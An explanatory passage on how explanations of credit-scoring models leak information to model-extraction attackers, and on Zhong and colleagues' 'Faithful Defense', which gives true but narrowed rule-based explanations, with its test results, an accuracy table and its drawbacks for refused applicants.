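Complexity doesn't prevent this kind of leak. In the small network above, the gradient is (0, 0) at the input (0, 0), (−6, 2) at (2, 0) and (−3, 8) at (5, 0). One neuron switches on between the first two inputs and the other between the last two, changing the gradient by (−6, 2) and then by (3, 6). These changes are multiples of the two neurons' weights, (3, −1) and (1, 2). Each explanation covers every feature at once, so for a network with one hidden layer, the number of explanations an attacker needs depends mainly on the number of neurons.

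The same explanations help with evasion, because they give the attacker the gradient without the hundreds of queries needed to estimate it from scores.

Decision trees and other rule-based models need explanations that don't rely on gradients, since their gradients are zero almost everywhere. The most direct explanation is the rule that led to the decision, but each rule reveals the model's decision for everyone it covers. Counterfactual explanations also leak information about the model, as Khouna and colleagues showed with their attack on trees.

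Zhong and colleagues developed Faithful Defense, a method that gives true explanations while revealing less about the model. It works on models made of rules, which refuse an applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. The explanation must include every condition of a rule the applicant met, but it may also include other conditions that are true of the applicant.

Suppose the bank refuses everyone with an income below 5,000 dollars, and 200 past applicants fit that description. A new applicant in this income group is 19 and has savings of less than 1,000 dollars. Of the 200, 150 also had low savings and 20 were aged 20 or younger. If the method can add one condition, it adds age, because that narrows the explanation the most. The bank then says that it refuses applicants aged 20 or younger with an income below 5,000 dollars. This is true, but it doesn't reveal that the bank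 also refuses older people with the same income.

The best combination of conditions is hard to find efficiently in every case. A simple alternative is to add conditions one at a time, each time choosing the one that excludes the most remaining past applicants. This always excludes at least 63% as many applicants as the best combination would, and usually takes less than a tenth of a second. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the service reuses it, so the attacker learns nothing new from it.

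Zhong and colleagues tested Faithful Defense on three credit data sets, with attackers who could send 2,000 queries. The attackers used the explanations to choose new queries and to make their copies more accurate. On the two larger data sets, copies were usually less faithful when the service used Faithful Defense than when it gave the original rule or added conditions at random. Sometimes they were about as unfaithful as copies made without explanations. The benefit was less clear on the smallest data set, which had 480 records.

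Zhong and colleagues also compared Faithful Defense with LIME, which explains a decision by approximating the model near one input. LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better after about 1,000 queries, but its explanations were often false. When treated as rules, they wrongly predicted a refusal for 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% of the people the model approved in the three data sets. Faithful Defense's explanations made no such errors.

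The rule-based models were about as accurate as the complex ones:

| Data set | Rule-based model | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 71.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| German Credit | 75.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% |
| Loan approval | 84.4% | 80.2% | 83.3% |

The lead over the random forest on the loan data is only four people in a test set of 96. Still, these results suggest that a lender doesn't need a model that nobody understands to keep its rules private or its predictions accurate.

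Faithful Defense only slows copying, because an attacker with enough queries can still copy the model from its labels alone. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether narrower explanations make evasion harder. They also assumed that the attacker knew how common each feature value was but not how the features were related, although an attacker with real credit records would know more.

The method also has drawbacks for applicants. The 19-year-old in the example might conclude that turning 21 would help, although only income matters. Zhong and colleagues defend such explanations on the grounds that the bank could split its rule into one for younger people and one for older people without changing any decisions. They would also tell applicants that there may be other reasons for the refusal. This makes the explanation accurate, and an applicant can use it to check whether the bank has the right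 income and age on file. But it is designed to hide which conditions mattered, which is often what a refused applicant most wants to know. According to Zhong and colleagues, the law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not to say how the applicant could get a different decision.
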